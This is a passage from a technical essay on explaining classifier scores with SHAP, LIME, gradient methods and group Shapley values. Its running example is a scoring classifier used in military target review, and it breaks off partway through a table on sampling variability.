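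The conditional rule gives B 20 points even though the classifier ignores B. Janzing and colleagues explain that this is consistent with the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to the value function, which changes when the program is given B. A reader would want a guarantee that any input the classifier ignores gets zero points, and the conditional rule does not provide it.

### True to the model or true to the data

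Janzing and colleagues argue for the interventional rule on causal grounds. A classifier's inputs cause its output, whatever causes what in the outside world. To measure the effect of one input, you therefore set it by hand and let the others vary as they usually do, and setting A by hand has no effect on B. They also note that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule, but found it hard to compute and used the interventional rule as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was the right quantity, and they object to later work that tried to "improve" it.

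Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right rule depends on what the user wants to learn. They use a lender's classifier to make the case for being true to the model. For each applicant, they replaced up to ten features with their average values, in the order given by the bars, and tracked the predicted log-odds of default. The predicted risk fell much faster when they used the order from the interventional bars. This result was almost certain in advance, because in a model that adds up weighted features, an interventional bar is the weight times the feature's distance from its average, which is exactly how far the log-odds move when that feature is set to its average.

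To show when an explanation should be true to the data, Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model they trained tended to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. Ranking genes by the conditional bars recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by the interventional bars, because the conditional rule gave credit to relevant genes that the model had dropped. A biologist looking for genes to test would want that. Chen and colleagues still conclude that most uses of explainable AI should be true to the model, since the aim is usually to explain the model itself.

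*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes the choice as a catch-22. One of its objections to the conditional rule is that the bars depend on which redundant features are in the chart. In the 80A example, A gets 40 points if it is the only feature listed, 20 if B is also listed, and 13.3 if a third copy is added, even though the classifier stays the same.

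The conditional rule is also hard to compute. Even with ten yes-or-no features, many combinations will have no matching record in a sample of 1,000 people. The program then needs a second model to estimate what such people would be like, and that model's errors end up in the bars. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) calls this extra estimation a disadvantage of the conditional rule and describes the debate over when to use each rule as still open.

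Kumar and colleagues object that the interventional rule makes the bars depend on how the model treats people who do not exist. A second classifier with the formula 80B gives every person in the data the same score as 80A does, but the interventional bars swap to 0 for A and 40 for B.

This is less of a drawback in target review than it sounds, because a wrong record can create the supposedly impossible person. Suppose A comes from intercepted calls and B from a phone company's billing data, and the two have always agreed. Then an intercepted call is attributed to the wrong man, so his A is 1 and his B is 0. He scores 80 under the first classifier and 0 under the second. A reviewer checking for errors needs to know which record the classifier uses, and the interventional bars show that in this example.

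The conditional rule is more useful to an auditor looking for a hidden proxy. Suppose developers keep clan membership out of a classifier, but location largely predicts it. The interventional bar for clan would be zero, which an auditor could mistake for proof that clan played no part. The conditional bar could reveal the connection. When Chen and colleagues left body mass index out of a mortality model, it got no interventional bar, but it got a conditional bar because it was correlated with features the model used. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor could also find a proxy by checking the correlations directly, so this is not a strong reason to put conditional bars on a reviewer's screen.

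### Leaving out impossible people

In *RelShap*, Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) propose a narrower fix. Many training tables come from databases in which one column determines another. In their loan example, an applicant's age determines the life stage column, but ordinary SHAP can still combine an age of 35 with the life stage "older". RelShap finds such rules in the database and excludes combinations that break them. For one rejected applicant, this cut the bar for life stage from 0.23 to zero and made age the top feature.

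They also built a test with a known answer. Their artificial model gives 1 to anyone over 50 and 0 to everyone else, but adds an extra amount whenever age and life stage contradict each other. No real person triggers the extra amount, so age alone decides every real score. With KernelSHAP, 31.8 percent of the combinations were impossible, and life stage ranked above age more often as the researchers increased the extra amount. A conditional method reduced the impossible combinations to 4.8 percent but still ranked life stage first for a substantial share of people. RelShap produced no impossible combinations and always ranked age first.

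Impossible combinations were also common outside the artificial test. On the other datasets, between 64 and 93 percent of the combinations that standard methods evaluated broke at least one rule, depending on the method and on how many kinds of rule the researchers counted. This is a strong reason to check what a SHAP program feeds to a classifier, but weaker evidence that reviewers would make better decisions with the corrected bars, because Lee and colleagues did not test those bars on people.

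Excluding impossible combinations does not settle the older dispute either. In the 80A example, A and B each determine the other, so a program that enforced both rules would give them 20 points each, just as the conditional rule does. RelShap also treats its rules as correct once a user has approved them. A rule that holds by definition, such as the one linking a phone count to a phone habit computed from that count, is safe to enforce. But a rule that intercepts and billing data always agree is only a regularity in past records, and enforcing it would exclude the error a reviewer needs to catch.

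### What to print beside the chart

Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the baseline, which critics often treat as a defect of these methods, is a fault only if the researcher does not state the baseline, or presents the result as the one correct answer when another baseline would change it. Otherwise, in their view, the bars should change with the baseline, because a different baseline means a different question. This seems right, but stating the baseline does not make the comparison useful. If an analyst stated that the bars compare a man with someone who has no phone, no address and no known relatives, the reviewer would still learn little from them.

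Their survey ends with a ten-item reporting checklist, which they offer to researchers as a proposal and not as an agreed standard. The table fills it in for the example score, using the average over residents:

| Item | Entry for the example |
|---|---|
| Model and output | The three-feature formula; the bars divide the displayed score |
| Features and display | Three yes-or-no features; bars in score points, with their signs |
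| Baseline | 1,000 adult residents drawn at random from October's records; average score 18.7 |
| Value function | Interventional |
| Coalitions or path | All eight coalitions |
| Axioms | Completeness, symmetry, dummy and linearity hold for the value function |
| Approximation | Exact for this sample; another sample could move the bars slightly |
| Sanity check | Not run; it would test whether the bars change when the model's weights are random |
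| Faithfulness and stability | Not measured |
| Known failure modes | The bars split the joint effect of contact and phone changes |

Most of this belongs in a document that technical staff check before anyone uses the chart. The value function needs an explicit entry even when everyone uses the same program, because TreeSHAP offers both an interventional setting and one that approximates the conditional rule. A reviewer with a few minutes for each case needs a much shorter note, printed with the bars:

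```
Target score 90. Threshold 60.

The bars explain why this score is higher than 18.7, the average for
1,000 adult residents drawn at random from October's records.

Contact with a listed person   +40.0
Frequent phone changes         +24.0
Location pattern                +7.3

The program fills in missing features from those residents' records,
without matching them to this man's other features.

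A short bar may mean that many residents share the trait. The
classifier may still rely on it, so check the record.
```

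## Drawing the bars with LIME or gradients, and what to do when methods disagree

LIME and gradient methods can produce the same kind of chart as SHAP, but they calculate the bars differently. For the man who scores 90, they can give a phone bar of 10 or 50 points, depending on the method and on settings that a chart rarely shows.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* as a way to explain any classifier, including one whose workings are secret. They named terrorism detection as a field where acting on a prediction in blind faith could be catastrophic. LIME assumes that even a very complicated model may be close to a straight line among cases that resemble the one under review. For the example score, the program takes four steps:

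1. It makes altered copies of the man's record by switching features off. Three features give eight versions, counting the original. With many features, the program draws a random sample of versions.
2. It runs the classifier on each version and records the score.
3. It gives each version a weight, which is larger for versions closer to the man's real record.
4. It finds the formula with a starting value and one number per feature that comes closest to the recorded scores, with errors on heavily weighted versions counting for more. Those numbers are the bars.

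Suppose first that all eight versions have equal weight. The best formula is then:

score ≈ −2.5 + 45C + 10L + 25P

The bars match the SHAP bars for the all-zero baseline, but LIME does not guarantee completeness. The formula gives the man 77.5 points instead of 90, and it is off by 12.5 points on each of the eight scores. It still accounts for 81 percent of the variation in the scores, which could look like a good fit in a technical report. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how well the formula fits and telling the user. For a target score, the most useful way to do that would be to print the formula's score for the man next to his real score.

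In practice LIME uses unequal weights. The original formula is:

weight = exp(−D² / σ²)

D is the distance between the copy and the real record. With yes-or-no features and ordinary straight-line distance, D² is the number of features that the program has switched off. The width, σ, sets how quickly the weight falls. At a width of 1, each feature switched off divides the weight by e, or about 2.7, and the best formula becomes:

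score ≈ −16.7 + 56.6C + 10L + 36.6P

The phone bar has grown by almost half because the versions closest to the man's file mostly have contact, and phone changes add 50 points for anyone with contact. Neither the classifier nor the man's file has changed.

Software packages use different default widths. In the R version of LIME, the default is the square root of the number of features, according to the textbook chapter *LIME and Neighborhood*. The Python source file *lime tabular* multiplies that by 0.75. The research project DEEL sets the width to 45 in its toolbox and warns users to adapt it to the size of their inputs. The next table puts each width into the original formula. The programs may scale weights slightly differently, so their actual bars could differ from those in the table.

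| Width | Contact | Phone changes | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69.1 | 49.1 | 10 |
| 1 | 56.6 | 36.6 | 10 |
| 1.30 (Python default for three features) | 52.2 | 32.2 | 10 |
| 1.73 (R default for three features) | 49.1 | 29.1 | 10 |
| 45 (DEEL default) | 45.0 | 25.0 | 10 |

A wide neighbourhood gives the average effect of phone changes over people with and without contact, while a narrow one gives their effect in someone very like this man, so none of these rows is a mistake. The narrow version probably suits reviewers better, because they usually doubt one or two records and accept the rest. But the chart doesn't show which version it uses, and the analyst who made it may never have looked at the setting.

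The bars also depend on how LIME makes the copies. For tabular data, the standard program draws each feature's value according to how common it is in the training data. If a fifth of the people in those data have contact and a fifth change phones often, equal weights give bars of 30 for contact, 10 for phone changes and 10 for location. The program also sorts numbers into ranges by default, so a bar might represent "three to six phones a year" and treat a man with three phones like a man with six. It shows only a limited number of bars. Ribeiro and colleagues used 10 in several experiments, and with that limit a missing bar may only mean that the feature ranked eleventh.

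Some features cannot be switched off. Everyone has an age, so the program has to replace it with a different one. The same problem comes up in chess, which researchers sometimes use as a stand-in for military decisions; one NATO study applied LIME to a chess program. *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations* notes that removing a king leaves an illegal position. Its adapted version of LIME can move a piece to another square instead, and it did about as well as the best existing techniques on 102 chess puzzles. Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, systematically removes pieces to divide a chess engine's evaluation among them. Chess explanations are easier to check, though, because a strong player can judge whether the highlighted piece mattered, while an analyst has no comparable way to judge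 a score for an altered person who doesn't exist.

The original evidence for LIME is encouraging but covers easy cases. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple classifiers on book and DVD reviews, and LIME found over 90 percent of the words the classifiers used. No classifier used more than 10 words for any review. A target classifier with hundreds of interacting features would be much harder to explain. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a model is far from linear even close to the case being explained.

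### Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. An analyst needs access to the model's internals to compute it efficiently. The model's output also has to change smoothly, as it does in most neural networks. A decision tree's output doesn't, because it stays flat until an input crosses a split and then jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

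The example score is a formula, so it has a gradient if you treat 0 and 1 as points on a continuous scale. The gradient for contact is 20 + 50P, which is 70 for this man. For phone changes it is 50C, which is 50, and for location it is 10. The LIME bars approach these values as the width shrinks. The three values add up to 130 instead of 80 because the contact and phone bars both include the 50 joint points.

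These bars are useful to a reviewer because each one equals what the man's score would lose if that trait alone disappeared. This works only because the formula is linear in each feature when the others are held fixed. Many classifiers instead flatten out near the top of their scale. If a feature adds evidence at a steady rate in log-odds, the same small step moves a probability of 99.9 percent about a ninetieth as far as it moves a probability of 90 percent. The bars can therefore be shortest for the people with the highest scores.

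SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the input, each with small random changes. It is mainly used for images, where a plain gradient tends to look speckled. In the example, the random changes cancel out, and the bars stay at 70, 50 and 10.

Integrated Gradients deals with the flattening by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the case. For a case x and a single baseline b, the formula in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) comes to:

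```
                          1
bar for i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫  [gradient for i at the point b + t(x − b)] dt
                          0
```

All three features rise together from the all-zero baseline to 1. The contact gradient climbs steadily from 20 to 70, for an average of 45. The phone gradient climbs from 0 to 50, for an average of 25, and the location gradient stays at 10. The bars are therefore 45, 25 and 10, which sum to 80. Completeness holds for Integrated Gradients in general, apart from small errors that arise because software samples the path at a limited number of points.

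The match with SHAP here is a product of the way the formula is written. Suppose developers build this classifier instead:

score = 10 + 20C + 10L + 50C²P

Squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, so all eight possible people keep the same scores and the same SHAP bars. But Integrated Gradients now gives 53.3 for contact and 16.7 for phone changes. The plain gradient for contact is 120, which is more than the man's whole score. The difference comes from how the formula handles fractional values, such as half a contact, which can't appear in the records.

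Gradient methods are therefore a poor choice for yes-or-no records, even when the classifier is a neural network. They suit inputs that vary continuously, such as pixel brightness or radar return strength, where a slightly different value still makes sense. SHAP is usually the better choice for tables of records, with TreeSHAP used for models made of trees. LIME is most natural where a program can easily remove parts of the input, such as words from an intercepted message, as long as the analyst reports the width.

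### Heat maps over images

When the input is an image, the features are pixels or patches, and the bars become a heat map. LIME greys out patches of similar neighbouring pixels and fits its line to the resulting scores. Gradient methods can colour every pixel separately. Grad-CAM uses gradients at a late layer of the network to produce a smoother, coarser map.

A bright region in a heat map shows which part of the image affected the output most, but not what the network recognised there. Suppose a classifier labels a man in drone footage as armed, and the map is bright over his hands. The network may have responded to a rifle, a spade, or just the posture of someone carrying something long, and the map would look reassuring in all three cases. Some heat-map methods also give much the same picture when the network's weights are random, which is a reason to test the method before relying on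 it.

Maps are more informative when the bright region is somewhere it shouldn't be. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using wolf photographs that all had snow in the background. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing the explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The error was easy to spot because snow is obviously not part of the animal. If a target classifier mistook a spade for a rifle, the bright region would be on the spade, where a reviewer would expect it, so the map would not reveal the mistake.

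*SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning*, a 2024 study by Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, tried nine explanation methods on six neural networks that recognise military vehicles in radar images. The networks identified between 87 and 94 percent of the vehicles correctly. Applying every method to every network produced 54 maps for each image. The maps varied widely in appearance and on tests of quality, and no method was clearly the best choice for every network. For one network, all nine maps of a cargo truck had a bright spot at the truck's tip. That agreement is decent evidence that the tip mattered, but an analyst would still have to work out which feature of the tip was important.

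The choice of baseline also matters in radar images. A vehicle casts a dark radar shadow, and the shadow's shape can help identify the vehicle. Bauer and colleagues warn that methods with a black baseline give the shadow no influence, and they recommend three other methods for studying it. One of these, Input × Gradient, multiplies the gradient by the pixel's brightness. This recommendation seems odd, because a nearly black pixel would still get almost no influence unless the analyst had rescaled the image first.

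Stramandinoli, Israelsen and colleagues at Raytheon wanted to explain aircraft classifiers whose internals are not available (*User-intuitive Explanations for Increasing the Transparency of Autonomous Agents*). They trained a second network as a stand-in and drew Grad-CAM maps for it. In the better examples, the maps for counting engines were bright over the wings, tail and engines. In others, the bright area was at the edge of the image and barely touched the aircraft, and a stand-in for counting tail fins didn't seem to work at all. Even a perfect map would explain only the stand-in, which could reach the same answer as the original classifier for different reasons. Stramandinoli and colleagues also argue that analysts want explanations in terms of concepts they use themselves, and that highlighted pixels from LIME or SHAP don't provide this.

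### How often the methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use these methods. 22 said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said the results often disagree. They cared about which features rank highest, in what order, and whether each one counts for or against the prediction. All but one said the sizes of the bars are not comparable across methods.

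Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures of agreement. The table shows their values for charts of the example score. The standard chart has bars of 45 for contact, 25 for phone changes and 10 for location. The second column compares it with the chart that divides up the man's rank in the population. In that chart, location comes second and phone changes last. The third column compares the standard chart with the plain gradient.

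| Measure | Standard chart and rank chart | Standard chart and gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement: share of the top two features that both charts have | 0.5 | 1 |
| Rank agreement: the same, but also in the same position | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sign agreement: the same, but with the same sign | 0.5 | 1 |
| Signed rank agreement: same position and same sign | 0.5 | 1 |
| Pairwise rank agreement: share of pairs of features in the same order | 0.67 | 1 |
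| Rank correlation: from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order | 0.5 | 1 |

The last column shows that two charts can agree perfectly on all six measures and still have bars of different sizes. The phone bar is 25 in the standard chart and 50 in the gradient chart. A reviewer who subtracts it from 90 to estimate the score without the phone record gets 65 from the standard chart, above the threshold of 60, and 40 from the gradient chart, below it. Data scientists may be right that bar sizes are not comparable, but a reviewer with a threshold is likely to do this subtraction anyway.

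Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients. They used enough samples for the results to settle, so the disagreements were not just variation between runs of the same method. One model was a neural network that predicts a criminal risk score from seven features. For that network, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in negatively correlated orders for some defendants, meaning that the two orders were closer to opposite than to identical. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. Disagreement tended to be similar or stronger in more complex models.

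On images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they used the same patches, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of only 0.001 on single pixels. On the criminal risk data, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad agreed well with each other but poorly with Integrated Gradients, as the arithmetic for the example score would suggest.

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people from universities and companies five pairs of charts, chosen because they disagreed strongly, and asked which chart they would rely on. People chose KernelSHAP in about two thirds of the disagreements that involved it, and Gradient × Input in only 7 percent. About a third of the reasons they gave were that one method had a better theory or a newer paper, and another third were that one chart fitted their intuition. When asked about their daily work, people described an ad hoc rule or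 said they did not know how to resolve a conflict in 86 percent of answers. Choosing by intuition would be especially risky in target review, since a reviewer who already suspects someone will find the more incriminating chart more convincing.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) explain much of the disagreement in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*. They showed that eight popular methods all fit a simple formula to the model and differ only in which altered cases they use and how they count errors. The LIME table is a small example of this, because changing the width alone moves the bars from nearly the gradient to the SHAP values. They also proved that no method can be best for every choice of cases, and recommend choosing the one that stays most faithful to the model over the cases the user cares about.

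That advice is sound but hard to follow. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* describes many competing measures of faithfulness, which leave users unsure how to choose between methods. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead describes training the model itself so that different methods agree about it. This would spare reviewers some confusion, but two charts that agree can both leave out the joint effect of contact and phone changes.

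Methods still disagree when the screen replaces the bars with a statement of what would have changed the decision. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2024) compared about 92,000 of these statements and found very high disagreement between methods. In the example, "he would be under the threshold without the contact" and "he would be under the threshold without the phone changes" are both true, and whoever designs the screen can choose which one to show.

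*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) makes the strongest claim, that one chart gives no tangible information about a complex model unless the developer also asserts that the model is simple or that the explanation stays stable for similar cases. This is convincing if the reviewer has only the chart, but too pessimistic if someone can rerun the model, because the chart can then at least suggest which record to test first.

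### What to do with two conflicting charts

Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that once a user has defined a concrete task, running the model many times can work better than many attribution methods. A reviewer needs to know which records the nomination depends on and whether those records are sound, and he rarely needs to decide which of two charts is right. The following steps are meant to help him identify and check those records, and technical staff could mostly automate them.

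1. Check that both charts explain the same version of the model, the same copy of the man's file and the same output. A chart of the score and a chart of the rank should differ.
2. Compare the baselines and settings. For SHAP or Integrated Gradients, look at the comparison case or population, and for LIME, look at the width and at how the program made the copies. If these explain the difference, both charts may be correct.
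3. Run a rerun test on each record that has a long bar in either chart. This means removing the record or correcting it to a plausible value, scoring the man again and reading the new score.
4. Remove records in pairs as well. If two records duplicate each other, removing either one alone may change nothing.
5. Check the underlying evidence for every record that brings the score below the threshold, even if one chart gives it no bar.
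6. If nobody can explain the conflict, do not count either chart as support for the nomination, and send both to the people who maintain the model.

With 20 records, the reruns in steps 3 and 4 cover 20 single removals and 190 pairs, which would take about a fifth of a second at one millisecond per run. Averaging the two charts would be even faster, but the average would not correspond to any particular comparison.

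The phone bars in the earlier two charts differ, at 25 and zero, because the charts use different baselines. The reviewer still needs the rerun, which gives a score of 40 without the phone changes, so he has to find out whether the handset register names the right man.

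## Adding feature bars up into source bars

In the example score, each feature comes from its own source, so a feature's bar is also the source's bar. Real files rarely have just one feature per source. Software can turn one month of intercepted calls into dozens of features, such as how often a man called, at what hours, and how many listed people he reached. A reviewer who doubts the intercepts wants one bar that combines all the features drawn from them.

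An analyst can compute a Shapley bar for every feature and add up the bars from the same source, or treat each source as one player, so that all its features enter the calculation together. The second method gives a group Shapley value, which can differ a good deal from the sum.

### Summing and grouping

Suppose a classifier gives 60 points to anyone who has called a listed person (C1), received a call from one (C2) and changed phones often (P). The first two features come from intercepts and the third from the handset register:

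score = 10 + 60 × C1 × C2 × P

The score gains the 60 points only once all three features are present. If the features are the players, each comes last in a third of the orders and gets 20, so the two contact bars add up to 40. Treating the two sources as the players instead gives each source 30, because each comes last in one of the two possible orders.

The Owen value also splits a source's bar among its features. It uses only the orders in which features from the same source are next to each other, which here means four of the six. Phone changes come last in two of those four, and each contact feature comes last in one.

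| Method | C1 | C2 | Contact in total | Phone changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of feature bars | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Group Shapley value | not split | not split | 30 | 30 |
| Owen value | 15 | 15 | 30 | 30 |

Owen values keep completeness, and they equal ordinary Shapley values when every source has just one feature, as *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) notes. They lose symmetry, according to *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026). In the table, the three features play identical roles in the formula, but phone changes get twice as much as either contact feature. That seems a reasonable trade-off for treating the sources equally. As before, none of these bars shows that the man would lose all 60 points if either source were wrong.

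In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) proved that summing and grouping agree if each group adds its points separately and the groups are statistically independent. The two methods can also agree when these conditions don't hold. For example, the 50CP term in the example score involves one feature from each of two sources, so with an all-zero baseline both methods split it 25 and 25.

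In simulations with ten features in three or five groups, Jullum and colleagues found that the two methods' results differed more as correlation between groups increased. Including products of two features from different groups made no visible difference in a linear model, but produced large gaps in a curved model even when the features were uncorrelated. Those gaps are odd because both methods should split a two-feature effect equally when features are uncorrelated. Sampling error may account for some of the gap.

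Grouping seems better for source bars, mainly because a sum of feature bars depends on how finely engineers divided each source. If the 60 points required nine contact features instead of two, summing would give contact 54 and phone changes 6, while grouping would still give 30 each. Grouping also takes much less computation, because sorting 50 features into five sources cuts the number of coalitions from about 10¹⁵ to 32.

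A summed bar can even move in the wrong direction. *Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) tests a credit model in which every late payment raises the predicted risk of default. When the number of late payments in one category rose from two to four, the summed bar for late payments fell from 1.33 to 1.16, while the group bar stayed at about 1.

A source bar can hide conflicting evidence. If one intercept feature adds 30 points and another subtracts 30, the intercept bar may be zero, and the reviewer won't see the conflict. The bars also depend on what counts as one source. If C1 and C2 come from two listening stations, one office might count them as one source and another as two. The phone bar would then be 30 in the first office and 20 in the second, for the same man and the same classifier. Naudot and colleagues warn against comparing bars from different groupings, so an army would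 need one definition of a source for all its charts.

### What happens when engineers re-code a feature

A summed bar can change when engineers record the same facts differently. In another example from *Why Groups Matter*, a lender counts payments under three months late and payments over three months late. It could instead count all late payments and those over three months late. Each pair of counts can be worked out from the other, and the model's predictions are the same. For one borrower, the summed bar for late payments is 1/2 with the first pair and 2/3 with the second. Replacing one of two figures from a company's accounts with a ratio of the two changed another summed bar from 0.66 to 0.50. A group Shapley value stays the same under any re-coding within the group that loses no information.

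Sorting numbers into ranges loses information. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, studied this with census data on 46,144 people in Virginia and a tree-based classifier that predicted whether each person earned over $50,000. Sorting ages into five or ten ranges moved the age bar's rank by as many as 20 places for some people. Where age had been the top feature, it often dropped three to five places.

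They trained a new classifier for each version of the data, so some of those shorter bars may correctly describe a classifier that knew less about age. A second set of experiments is more worrying because the classifier stayed the same. For one person, sorting ages into 12 ranges and using the median age of that person's range moved age from first place to fifth. In health insurance data on 25,524 people, merging the White and Black categories brought the race bar close to zero. For 98 percent of people, the bars still added up to the classifier's original decision.

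The race figures have another weakness, because the classifier read race as several yes-or-no columns and Hwang and colleagues added up the bars for those columns. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls this a "common misconception", and *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) calls it generally unjustified and false. The true race bars could therefore have been somewhat larger or smaller. Age was a single column, so the age results don't have this problem.

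A target classifier could record phone changes as a count, a range or a yes or no. If engineers switch formats, a reviewer should not take a shorter phone bar as evidence that the man's behaviour has changed.

### One report that looks like two

Suppose an analyst's report on a single intercepted call supplies two features for the example score. One is "spoke to a listed person" and the other is "linked to a listed person's network". The classifier averages them and uses the average in place of C. The man still scores 90, but his chart now has four bars:

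```
Frequent phone changes                    +25.0
Spoke to a listed person                  +22.5
Linked to a listed person's network       +22.5
Location pattern                          +10.0
```

This looks like a stronger case than the original chart, because a reviewer could easily take the two contact bars, which both come from one report, as separate sources that confirm each other. Phone changes also now rank first instead of contact. If the report supplied five features instead of two, each would get 9 points and rank below the location pattern.

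Adding up the two contact bars gives 45, as before, but only because this classifier takes an average. It could instead require both features, or accept either one. Because both features come from the same report and always agree, all three classifiers would give every real person the same score. Location gets 10 points in each case, and the other bars are:

| How the classifier combines the two features | Summed contact bar | Phone bar with summing | Grouped contact and phone bars | Score without one contact feature | Score without both |
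|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the average | 45 | 25 | 45 and 25 | 55 | 20 |
| Requires both | 53.3 | 16.7 | 45 and 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Accepts either | 36.7 | 33.3 | 45 and 25 | 90 | 20 |

Grouping gives the right answer in every row, as long as the analyst knows that the features belong together. The analyst also needs to know this for the rerun test, because removing one contact feature at a time can leave the score at 90.

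An attribution method that uses only the classifier and its rows of numbers cannot show that two features came from the same report. Suppose two armies have identical classifiers and rows, but the first army's two contact features come from one report, while the second army's come from separate reports by independent agencies. The method must draw the same chart for both, even though only the second army has corroboration. Correlation between the features doesn't reveal their origin either, because two accurate, independent sources will usually agree, and two features from one report can disagree if the software extracts one of them badly.

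*Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves a related limit with two identical models, either of which can do the whole job alone. Each model gets a Shapley value of one half, so a positive value is not evidence that a model adds anything the other lacks.

Duplicating features can cut the SHAP credit of the originals by about half. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, added exact copies of 20 features to a malware detector's data. The originals' total SHAP credit fell from 4.08 to 2.06, and the copies received 2.26, while the detector's accuracy did not change. Adding the bars for the originals and copies gave a total about 6 percent higher than the original one. *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data* (2020) also found that summing did not recover the original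 values after redundant features were added to a neural network's data.

A second type of tree-based detector gave less predictable results. When Mohseni and colleagues added up to 100 copies per feature group, the originals lost 38 percent of their credit on average, but some groups lost over 80 percent and a few gained. Mohseni and colleagues describe the detectors as fixed, but a tree can only use columns that were in its training data, so they presumably retrained the detectors with the copies. Part of the shift would then come from which copy each tree happened to use.

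Double counting can also occur in the score itself. Suppose the two contact features usually came from separate reports in the training data. The classifier could reasonably learn to give a man more points when he has both. If a single report then supplies both features for this man, his score will be too high, and even bars that explain the score perfectly will include the extra points.

To prevent this, the software that creates the features has to record which report each one came from. It also has to record the original observation behind each report, since two agencies may write separate reports about the same informant's claim. Lee and colleagues show that some of this tracing is technically possible with their RelShap software, which can follow each row of a training table back to the database records behind it. The same kind of link could group features by report. In one business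 dataset, using these links to exclude impossible combinations replaced nearly all of the top three features.

### Features that mix sources

Some features depend on more than one source. Suppose L in the example score is 1 only if phone-location data place the man at an address an informant named. The location bar of 10 then depends on both the phone data and the informant.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) faced a similar problem in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, with genes that belong to several biological pathways. They added up the bars in each pathway and then scaled the results to remove the double counting. If an analyst scaled every source by the same factor, the bars in the example would be 40 for the intercepts, 22.2 for the handset register, and 8.9 each for the phone-location data and the informant. The intercept bar would shrink from 45 to 40 because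 of an overlap that does not involve the intercepts.

A better method would be to treat the sources as the players and rebuild the features whenever a source is left out. When the program leaves out the informant, it recalculates L without the informant's address list and gets 0. The intercepts and register keep their 45 and 25, and the phone-location data and the informant get 5 each. This takes more work, because the program has to rerun both the classifier and the software that creates the features.

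### Scores that feed other scores

A "location pattern" is probably the output of another model that compares the man's movements with those of listed people, rather than a value an analyst reads directly from a phone record. If so, the bar shows how much that output contributed to the classifier's score, but the reviewer still doesn't know which records produced it.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee describe this arrangement in banking, where a loan model may use a credit score from another company's model. Their method, DeepSHAP, works backwards through the models to estimate how much each original input contributed. Suppose the location model's output rises from 0 to 1 for this man, with 0.4 of the rise due to phone-location data and 0.6 due to the intercepted call. DeepSHAP then splits the 10-point location bar into 4 points for the phone-location data and 6 for the call. The intercepts now account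 for 51 points instead of 45, because the same call affects the score by two routes.

General-purpose methods such as KernelSHAP would need access to both models to do this. With DeepSHAP, each owner can compute the bars for its own model and share only those numbers. But all the owners have to compare the man with the same baseline people, so agencies that may not even share the names of their sources would have to cooperate. If an agency refuses, the chart should label the bar as the output of that agency's model, with unknown inputs.

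### Points for missing data

A classifier can also learn to treat a missing record as a sign of membership. Suppose listed militants often use unregistered phones, so the classifier adds 25 points for any man absent from the handset register. A source chart might then show "Handset register +25" for someone who has no entry in it. He may be hiding a phone, but he may also share his brother's, or the army's copy of the register may leave out his district. The label should read "No entry in handset register".

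Missing data also complicates the rerun test. Suppose the register entry for the man who scores 90 really belongs to someone else. Changing the entry to "does not change phones often" lowers his score to 40. Deleting it removes the same 50 points but adds 25 for the missing entry, so he scores 65 and stays over the threshold of 60. The reviewer needs to see both scores, because they still don't know whether this man has an entry of his own.

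## Checking that the chart comes out the same twice

An analyst can run the same explanation software twice on the same man and classifier and get two different charts. The chart can also change when developers retrain the classifier, even if the man's score stays the same. Two men with nearly identical records can get quite different charts. These problems have different causes, and fixing one usually leaves the others in place.

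### Two runs on the same man

SHAP software often uses a small background sample to save time, and each run may draw different people. Suppose half the population changes phones often, and nobody in it has contact with a listed person or the location pattern. Against the whole population, the man who scores 90 has bars of 57.5 for contact, 12.5 for phone changes and 10 for location, but a program that draws only four people could produce any of these charts:

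| People in the sample who change phones often | Contact | Phone changes | Location | Chance of this sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 45 | 25 | 10 | 6% |
| 1 of 4 | 51.25 | 18.75 | 10 | 25% |
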